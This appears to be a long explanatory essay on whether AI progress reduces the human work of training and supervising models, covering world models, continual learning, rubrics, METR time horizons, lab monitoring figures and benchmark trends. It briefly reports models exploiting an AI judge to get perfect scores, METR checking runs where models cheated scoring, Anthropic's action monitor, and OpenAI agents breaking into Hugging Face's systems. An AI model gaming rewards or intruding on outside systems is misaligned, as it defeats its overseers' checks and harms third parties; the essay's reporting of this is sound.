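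A newer preprint by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun deals with a weakness of existing JEPAs, which is that they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes the preprint's example of a boat crossing a river with a hidden current. The model predicts where the boat will land if it steers left, and the boat lands two metres downstream of that point. To estimate where the boat would have landed if it had steered right, the method adds the same two metres to its prediction for steering right. This works over short intervals because the effects of steering and current each grow in proportion to time, while their interaction grows with the square of time, so it starts out much smaller. Another proposal gives the predictor an explicit probability distribution over futures, but so far only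 theory and toy experiments support it, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

None of this yet approaches the generality of a language model. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls earlier results in planning "promising yet still limited". Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, presents the company as a fundamental research project that cannot release a product in three months. In September 2026 its head of world models still described a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

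World models could also become important without JEPA. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) is a transformer that generates images and video, and the company reports that Atlas improves with more computation. Filmmakers and game designers need images and video, so they have a reason to pay for pixel prediction even if robots don't need it. Revenue from a large market could then fund improvements in generators that robot makers also use.

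### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun often compares language models with small children. In the version Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports from a Paris conference, a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun's lectures supply the arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

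16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

He estimates that a large language model is trained on about 30 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The two totals are nearly equal, but a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the text.

The obvious objection is that a child mostly sees the same rooms and faces, and each moment looks much like the last. Text is also partly predictable. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, converted from natural logarithms, is 2.8 bits per token, or a little over a third of a byte. So a good model can predict all but about an eighth of the text, which leaves roughly 10¹³ bytes of new information. A child's eyes would supply more than that only if at least one byte in eleven were new. Nobody knows the true fraction. The retina removes some repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve,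 but a lot evidently remains.

LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A network can learn to predict a hidden part of a scene only because the rest of the scene contains information about it. It could learn nothing from pure noise, even though noise contains the most new information. LeCun is right, but this also means that the comparison, which only counted bytes, cannot show which source a network can learn more from.

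V-JEPA 2, a more direct test, learned from a million hours of video, over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. At four frames a second and 256 by 256 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, that is about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or some 25 times LeCun's figure for the child. Yet the robot that used it grasped a box in a quarter of its attempts. Its network is tiny next to a brain, so a larger one might learn more from the same video. Still, it's hard to argue that language models lack a child's abilities mainly because they have seen too little. Children also choose where to look, pick things up and drop them, and are born with a brain that evolution has shaped.

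### Do errors compound?

LeCun's other well-known argument concerns the way language models write. They produce one token at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of being a mistake that takes the answer off course, and that mistakes occur independently. The chance that an answer of n tokens contains none is

P(no error) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an error rate, e, of 0.1 percent, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no errors. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is less than one in 20,000. LeCun concludes that better training can lower e but cannot stop this chance from falling exponentially as answers get longer.

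The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that no mistake can be undone. Models trained with reinforcement learning often check a step, find it wrong and try another. If a model catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.01 percent and the chance of getting 1,000 tokens right rises to 90 percent. It also helps if a program can recognise a correct answer, because when each attempt succeeds 37 percent of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed about 90 percent of the time.

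The argument still partly holds. At the same repair rate, the chance that a 10,000-token answer is correct falls back to 37 percent, so longer tasks need better correction. Some tasks also have no reliable checker, and a model trying to correct an error may repeat the misunderstanding that caused it.

Errors also compound in JEPAs. Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions become less accurate the further ahead it predicts, because each one builds on the one before. To limit this, the robot makes one movement, looks again and replans. A programming agent gets similar feedback when it runs its code and reads the error message. Compounding error is a reason to give any system frequent outside feedback, and it depends little on whether the system predicts tokens or representations.

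### Learning by acting

LeCun's long-term plan, as *VJEPA* (2026) summarises it, is to stack several predictors that work over different timescales, and to let an agent plan without an explicit model of rewards. Silver and Sutton instead make rewards central to their approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the work on AlphaGo and its successors, and Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*.

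They argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things people do, but probably cannot make it much better than people. In mathematics, programming and science, they expect developers to use up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. That data also lacks new theorems and inventions. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions keeps producing new data, which gets harder as the agent improves.

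Proponents' main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more, about a thousand for each human proof, by working with software that checks every step.

Silver and Sutton propose four changes to extend this to the rest of life. Agents would learn over months or years instead of in separate conversations. They would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through text. Their rewards would measure the consequences of their actions. They would also reason in ways that need not resemble human thought, for example by planning with a world model.

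The change in rewards matters most for human input. In current preference training, a rater judges an answer without seeing what happens when somebody follows it. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert can rate a cake recipe, or a person can bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was good. Both involve human judgement, but only the second can reward a recipe that the expert would have underrated. Many other measurements could serve as rewards, such as exam results, costs or the strength of a new material.

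A single number is a poor measure of what someone wants. A fitness agent rewarded for a user's daily step count might push an injured user to keep walking. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a second network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal, and adapts when the user is dissatisfied. They only sketch this idea and report no experiment with it. They also concede that earlier reinforcement learning never moved beyond games and simulators, which have precise rewards, to open-ended problems. Real-world feedback is also slow, and adding more agents would not let anyone finish a drug trial overnight.

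None of this requires developers to discard language models. Silver and Sutton think that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, and they expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of independent learning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a step in that direction. Sutton's own view is more radical. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he applied the bitter lesson to language models and doubted that they are a good starting point. AlphaProof and current reasoning models are evidence against this view, since both began with human data.

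People would still need to monitor AI systems that learn from less human data. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that systems may become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round.

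### Learning after release

Agents can learn over months only if they retain some of what they learn each day. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skills from new experience after training has ended. A released language model does not do this by itself, because its parameters are frozen. A conversation changes only the model's input, and anything the model learns from it is lost unless software saves it.

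Developers have good reasons to freeze the parameters. When a network trains on new material, the changes can overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers, then lost that skill when it learned to add two. A fixed model is also easier to test, because people use the same version that passed the safety checks.

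A model with frozen parameters can still learn in some ways. GPT-3 picked up new tasks from examples in its prompt, and Silver and Sutton count this kind of adaptation as learning from experience. A model can also write notes and read them the next day. The disagreement is over how much a model can learn in these ways. Notes can easily preserve a customer's address or the cause of yesterday's bug, but it's less clear that they can preserve a skill that takes thousands of attempts to acquire.

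*Titans*, a paper by Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research from the end of 2024, adds a memory that does change during use. The memory is a small network M inside the larger model. As the model reads each token, the memory updates its own parameters:

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here ℓ is the memory's error on the new input xₜ, and its gradient ∇ℓ shows how to change the parameters to reduce that error. A surprising input gives a large gradient, so it changes the memory more. S carries some of that surprise over to the next tokens. θ sets how strongly the memory reacts, η sets how long the surprise lasts, and α sets how much of the old memory to erase. Behrouz and his colleagues tested models of up to 760 million parameters on language modelling, common-sense questions, DNA sequences and forecasting. They also tested whether the models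 could find facts in very long texts, and report that the design can handle more than two million tokens.

Their 2025 follow-up with Meisam Razaviyayn, *Nested Learning*, treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In a normal transformer, attention adapts with every token, while the parameters never change after training. The team's experimental model, Hope, adds layers that update at speeds in between. With up to 1.3 billion parameters, it did better than a standard transformer on language modelling and common-sense reasoning.

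Good recall over two million tokens is useful, but getting better at a job over several months requires much more. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, and many designs that look good at that size lose their advantage in larger models. If the idea does scale, developers may well add it to today's general-purpose models instead of replacing them.

### Learning more from less

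Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a more basic complaint. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. His example is a programming model that fixes one bug and introduces another, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He compares such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and says that a student who also did well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks developers may be training models to be like the first student because they design reinforcement learning tasks with the published tests in mind.

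A common reply is that evolution gives people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn these quickly, which suggests to him that they have a better learning method than models do. Developers could still get around the problem by training models on so many tasks that few remain unfamiliar. InstructGPT's partial success in languages that were rare in its training also shows that some skills transfer. Broad training and some transfer might be enough for a very useful product, but the model would still not learn new things quickly.

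Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expects research to matter most again, now with much larger computers. He has not disclosed the method his company is pursuing, so it is harder to assess than his view of the field.

Jerry Tworek, who helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models before he left in January 2026, says that a model has no good way to change its beliefs when it fails. He would not call a system generally intelligent until it can get itself unstuck. For example, in the reinforcement learning recipe with 16 attempts per problem, a model with a one percent chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts 85 percent of the time (0.99¹⁶), and it learns nothing from identical scores. Developers can add easier versions of the problem or give credit for partial solutions, but somebody has to design these, which brings back some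 of the human work that automatic grading removed.

François Chollet, a former Google researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. His test, ARC, began as a set of puzzles with coloured grids, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Language models once did very badly on it, but their scores have since risen steeply. Chollet wants to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which the system searches for a short program that explains the examples and a neural network suggests where to search. His critics can fairly reply that a method can win without being efficient, as the vision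 transformer did when it beat convolutional networks after training on far more images.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that more data can solve the problem. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he discussed a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples. The last digit of an even binary number is always 0, so the network never learned to output a 1 there and failed on odd numbers. A person sees at once that the rule is to copy every digit. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to variables whatever their values.

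Language models that write and run programs already do some of this, and so does AlphaProof with its proof checker. Marcus sees such systems as support for his view, with some reason, because the exact part of the work happens outside the network. But they are still language models with tools attached, so a developer can follow much of his advice without replacing the model.

### What would settle it

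The critics differ in how much they would keep and in how easily the future could prove them wrong.

| Who | What would stay | Date or test |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Transformers and self-supervised learning; language models for code and other text | In January 2025 he gave language models three to five more years as the leading approach |
| Silver and Sutton | Language models as a foundation | Agents' own experience exceeds human data in amount and quality; they called the transition "imminent" in 2025 |
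| *Titans* and *Nested Learning* | Next-word prediction and, in *Titans*, attention | No date; the designs would have to keep their advantage at much larger sizes |
| Sutskever | Neural networks and large computers | Five to 20 years until a system learns as well as a person |
| Tworek | Reinforcement learning as one part of training | His start-up reportedly aims to train with 100 times less data |
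| Chollet | Deep learning, as a guide for program search | New versions of ARC; general intelligence around 2030 |
| Marcus | Neural networks, as one component | A wager over difficult tasks that ends in 2027 |

LeCun's forecast is the easiest to check because it specifies what will be displaced and by when. Its deadline falls between 2028 and 2030, and his own company may not have a replacement ready by then. In June 2026, he said of human-level systems, "It's not going to happen next year," Observer reported. Sutskever's range extends to 2045, and a transformer with a better training method could fulfil his forecast. Tworek's target, a model that matches current ones with a hundredth of the data, would be the most informative about human input. Reaching it would show that today's models need so much text because of how they are trained, and the result could be judged without agreement on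 what counts as a new paradigm.

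## The case that human work moves instead of shrinking

Many forecasters, both those who expect current models to last and those who expect a replacement, think people will contribute less to training. Others agree that developers need fewer simple labels, such as votes on photographs, but think people then take on harder work. That work includes writing problems that only experts can solve, rubrics for grading the answers, and practice environments in which agents attempt long tasks. It also includes checking the results, which get longer as models take on bigger jobs.

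Human work has clearly changed, but it's much harder to show that the total hasn't fallen, because nobody publishes the hours worked.

### Problems, rubrics and environments

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, used to grade answers that a program can't check against a single solution. For HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. A criterion might add points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or subtract them for naming the wrong dose. A language model checks each answer against the list. HealthBench is meant for testing models, but developers can also use such scores as rewards in training.

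A practice environment takes more work to build. To train an agent to pay invoices, for example, someone has to set up a copy of the accounting software, invent plausible suppliers and debts, write the instruction, and write a program that checks which invoices the agent paid. They also have to make sure the agent can't pass the check without doing the job.

An hour of this work produces more training than an hour of voting on photographs, because an environment can grade thousands of attempts. But once a model solves a problem every time, it learns nothing more from that problem. The developer then needs a harder one, which fewer people can write. This is the best reason to expect demand for expert work to last, unless models learn to write good problems themselves.

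### One grade for a long attempt

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has explained why automatic rewards leave so much for people to do. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that reinforcement learning "is terrible", though he thinks the earlier method of imitating people was worse.

In Karpathy's example, a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem, and three reach the correct answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before finding the solution. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work produces a single score, which the algorithm applies to the whole attempt.

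Information theory shows how narrow the straw is. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A reward for success or failure provides at most one bit of information, when the two outcomes are equally likely. If three attempts in a hundred succeed, it provides 0.19 bits. An attempt may be 10,000 tokens long. In pre-training, a text of that length would provide about 28,000 bits of correction, at the 2.8 bits per token implied by Chinchilla's predicted loss. This comparison exaggerates the difference in value, because most of those 28,000 bits concern wording and incidental facts, while the reward concerns exactly what the developer wants. Still, the reward provides no more than one bit even when an attempt takes a day instead of a minute.

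The noise does less damage when there are many attempts. A detour that doesn't affect the outcome should turn up about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones. Algorithms that compare attempts raise the detour's probability when it appears in a success and lower it when it appears in a failure, so the effects roughly cancel. This is one reason reinforcement learning has worked well in mathematics and programming. Making many attempts takes computing power, and longer tasks require more of it.

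The obvious remedy is to reward each step. Karpathy points out that a final answer can simply be compared with the known solution, but nobody has a good automatic way to give credit for a partial one. Laboratories have tried using language models as judges, but the model being trained learns to exploit their weaknesses. In one case he describes, the scores suddenly became perfect because the judge was giving full marks to answers that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like that had appeared in the judge's training data. Developers can add the example, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thinks this method may work for 10 or 20 training steps and fail by 100 or 1,000.

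Until somebody solves this, people have to supply the missing detail by writing rubrics, splitting long tasks into stages and checking that high scores reflect good work. Karpathy expects this to change eventually through new algorithms in which a model reviews its own attempt and works out which parts went well. He guesses that the field needs three to five more advances of that size. His argument therefore supports the third position for some years, but only until those algorithms exist.

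In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy gives two reasons for the dramatic progress of programming agents. The first is that tests can score code automatically, while writing is much harder to judge. The second is that business customers pay well for code, so AI developers concentrate on it. On this account, the need for human judges should last longest in fields where quality is a matter of opinion or where results take years to appear.

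### What the spending shows

The companies that supply expert work grew fast in 2025, though the figures are unaudited. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Surge AI had taken in over $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for its rival Scale AI. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, raised $350 million that October at a valuation of $10 billion. It said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, which would be about $550 million a year. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments over the following year.

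These numbers measure different things. Revenue and payments to contractors reflect work that customers bought. A valuation reflects what investors expect. Meta's deal also brought it Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. The Anthropic figure comes from a discussion, and money spent on environments pays for software and computers as well as people.

Even accurate figures wouldn't settle the argument about human input, because spending has three parts:

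spending = price of an hour × hours per unit of capability × units of capability.

Suppose developers replace casual workers with specialists who charge three times as much per hour but need half as many hours for each unit of capability. If the developers also build five times as much capability, total hours rise 2.5-fold and spending rises 7.5-fold. A forecaster who predicted that models would need less human input per unit of capability would be right, and so would one who predicted that human work would grow.

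The spending does rule out the simplest version of the first position, in which people soon have nothing left to teach the models. Developers wouldn't pay professionals at these rates if free text and automatic tests were enough. But there is no agreed unit of capability, so nobody can calculate the middle term of the equation or how fast it is falling.

### How long a task can a model finish?

Once a model is in use, the human work is mostly supervision. The best-known measure of how much a model can do by itself comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

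As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives an 80 percent chance. If k were 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours would have an 80 percent horizon of one hour. The same curve would put its 99 percent horizon at under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

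The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, but people often mistake it for how long a model can work unattended. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for instance, reports METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR explicitly rejects that reading. When agents finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than a person would.

A model's reliability can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell in advance which tasks it would always complete could safely check much less of its work.

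The newest values are unreliable because the test has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where the curve crosses 50 percent. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent reduction. The 80 percent horizons might rise by about 20 percent.

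All this applies mainly to software and research tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when graders consider the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The human times came from people who were new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon means a day's work for a new contractor, which an experienced employee might do much faster.

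Measuring a model's independence is fairly labour-intensive. METR uses software and manual checks to look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring, and several people review the suspicious runs. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks per model.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how their own staff use agents. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

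An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. The figure also doesn't distinguish a researcher who rescued a failing agent from one who added a preference halfway through. OpenAI concludes that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. But by the same count, agents did a lot of work unaided, completing somewhat less than half of the successful tasks without intervention.

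By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, nobody can watch everything the agents do. Some human work has disappeared. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. But high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

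Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude still worked under close direction far more often than it led. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5.

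Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's complaints included the size and wording of a staff survey. That review predates the 26 percent figure, but it is a reason to trust the direction of the change more than its size.

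Anthropic's monitoring figures show how little human review can go into monitoring a large number of AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system picked out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and sent about 50 of them to people. This closely resembles the arrangement that Shah and colleagues proposed, in which cheap software screens the work before any expensive judgement is used. The monitoring does not include ordinary checking by the engineers who asked for the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck in that checking.

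Anthropic attributes the bottleneck to Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If writing code takes half of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of only 1.8. Even instant code couldn't do better than 2, because the other half, which includes review, takes as long as before. People end up spending most of their time on whatever AI hasn't accelerated.

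### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on review comes from outside the laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it.

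Developers who took up AI early were already more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If everyone responded to the target by splitting their work into 10 percent more pull requests, that increase would cancel out. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, can still give a wrong estimate if developers changed their habits in the same month they started using AI.

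Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase would probably have happened without AI. The preferred estimate, which adjusts for everything that affected the whole company in a given month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. About 12 percent came as soon as someone started using it, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, one of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

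Developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical change grew. Review changed even more:

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

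The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before (3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89). The number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. These figures count reviews, not hours, and a silent approval may take seconds. Still, total human checking at this company probably rose while the checking of each change fell, and this pattern makes the spending figures hard to interpret.

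The researchers detected no damage from the missing attention. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and code that is merely hard to maintain. The company also had an unlimited AI budget and a lot of new code. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was small and statistically uncertain, so the study is better read as a favourable case than a typical one.

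Adding more AI reviewers might not replace human reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. When the AI reviewers raised a point that no human had, it was correct 81.8 percent of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9 percent of cases, compared with 3.4 percent for two humans. Three AI reviewers together covered 83 percent of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46.3 percent of the humans' criticisms. If AI code reviewers behave similarly, adding a third or fourth one would catch fewer new mistakes than adding a person.

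### Able to work alone, or safe to leave alone

Horizons, interventions and ratings such as AL4 describe what a system can do. Whether to leave it unsupervised also depends on what a mistake would cost and whether anyone would notice in time. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance of a serious mistake, d the chance that the check would catch it, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of checking. Take a review that costs $100 and catches half of all serious mistakes. If two percent of an agent's jobs contain one, the review pays for itself whenever a mistake would cost more than $10,000.

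A better model lowers p, which weakens the case for checking. But people also give a better model bigger jobs and wider access, which raises L. If mistakes become ten times rarer but do ten times as much damage, the case for checking is as strong as before. Longer and more complicated work can also lower d or raise c, because a reviewer needs more time to understand it. So a model could finish nearly every task it is given and still need as much supervision as a weaker one, though people can leave it unchecked on low-stakes work such as sorting holiday photographs.

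The incidents of 2026 pushed laboratories towards more oversight of their most capable systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training, tightened restrictions on its research systems and extended its monitoring. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic, which had its own incidents, plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

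## Whether more compute still buys more capability

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues predicted by extrapolation that larger training runs would keep producing better models. Some observers already thought progress was slowing, because OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed them that February. Results up to late 2026 show no slowdown, but compute (the arithmetic operations that developers use on a model) is only one of several possible causes of the continued progress. The results also don't show that models need less data.

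### One scale for many tests

A test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. By June 2026 Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

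expected score = σ(s × (C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Software estimates all the values together from models that took overlapping sets of tests, and a model needs at least four results to get a score.

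Epoch's index has arbitrary units, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Epoch AI compares this with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the change in April 2024 and estimated about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The size of the acceleration depends on where the analyst splits the data, but it is large in both analyses.

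| Record-setting model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed point of the scale | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 162.0 |

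Epoch has since given GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167. Its trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted 165.3 for that date. The AI blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that by late November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Fable on Epoch's index.

The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain. The 17-point rise since GPT-5 is much too large to be explained by this uncertainty. A more serious weakness is that developers can train models with particular benchmarks in mind, and the index then overstates what those models can do elsewhere.

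### From near zero to full marks

AI scores on difficult mathematics problems have risen quickly. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of original problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 contains the hardest, research-level ones. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

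In the correction, Epoch addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, but those errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if the same share of Tier 4 problems had been faulty and impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58 percent on the old set.

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the solver has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers from earlier turns. ARC Prize uses a standard harness to compare models from different developers. It also reports results from a "provider adapter" harness, which for OpenAI's models uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

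| Model | Tested | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Around launch, spring 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By late November 2026 | 70.3% | 100.0% |

OpenAI's claim that its models have exhausted the test rests on the right-hand column. The standard results give a fairer picture of progress, which was still very fast, with scores rising from almost nothing to 70 percent in eight months. The adapter, which improves the software around GPT-6.2 Astra but doesn't change the model itself, added 30 points. It also cut the cost of the run from $24,200 on the standard harness to $4,100, according to the ARC Prize figures that thezvi quotes.

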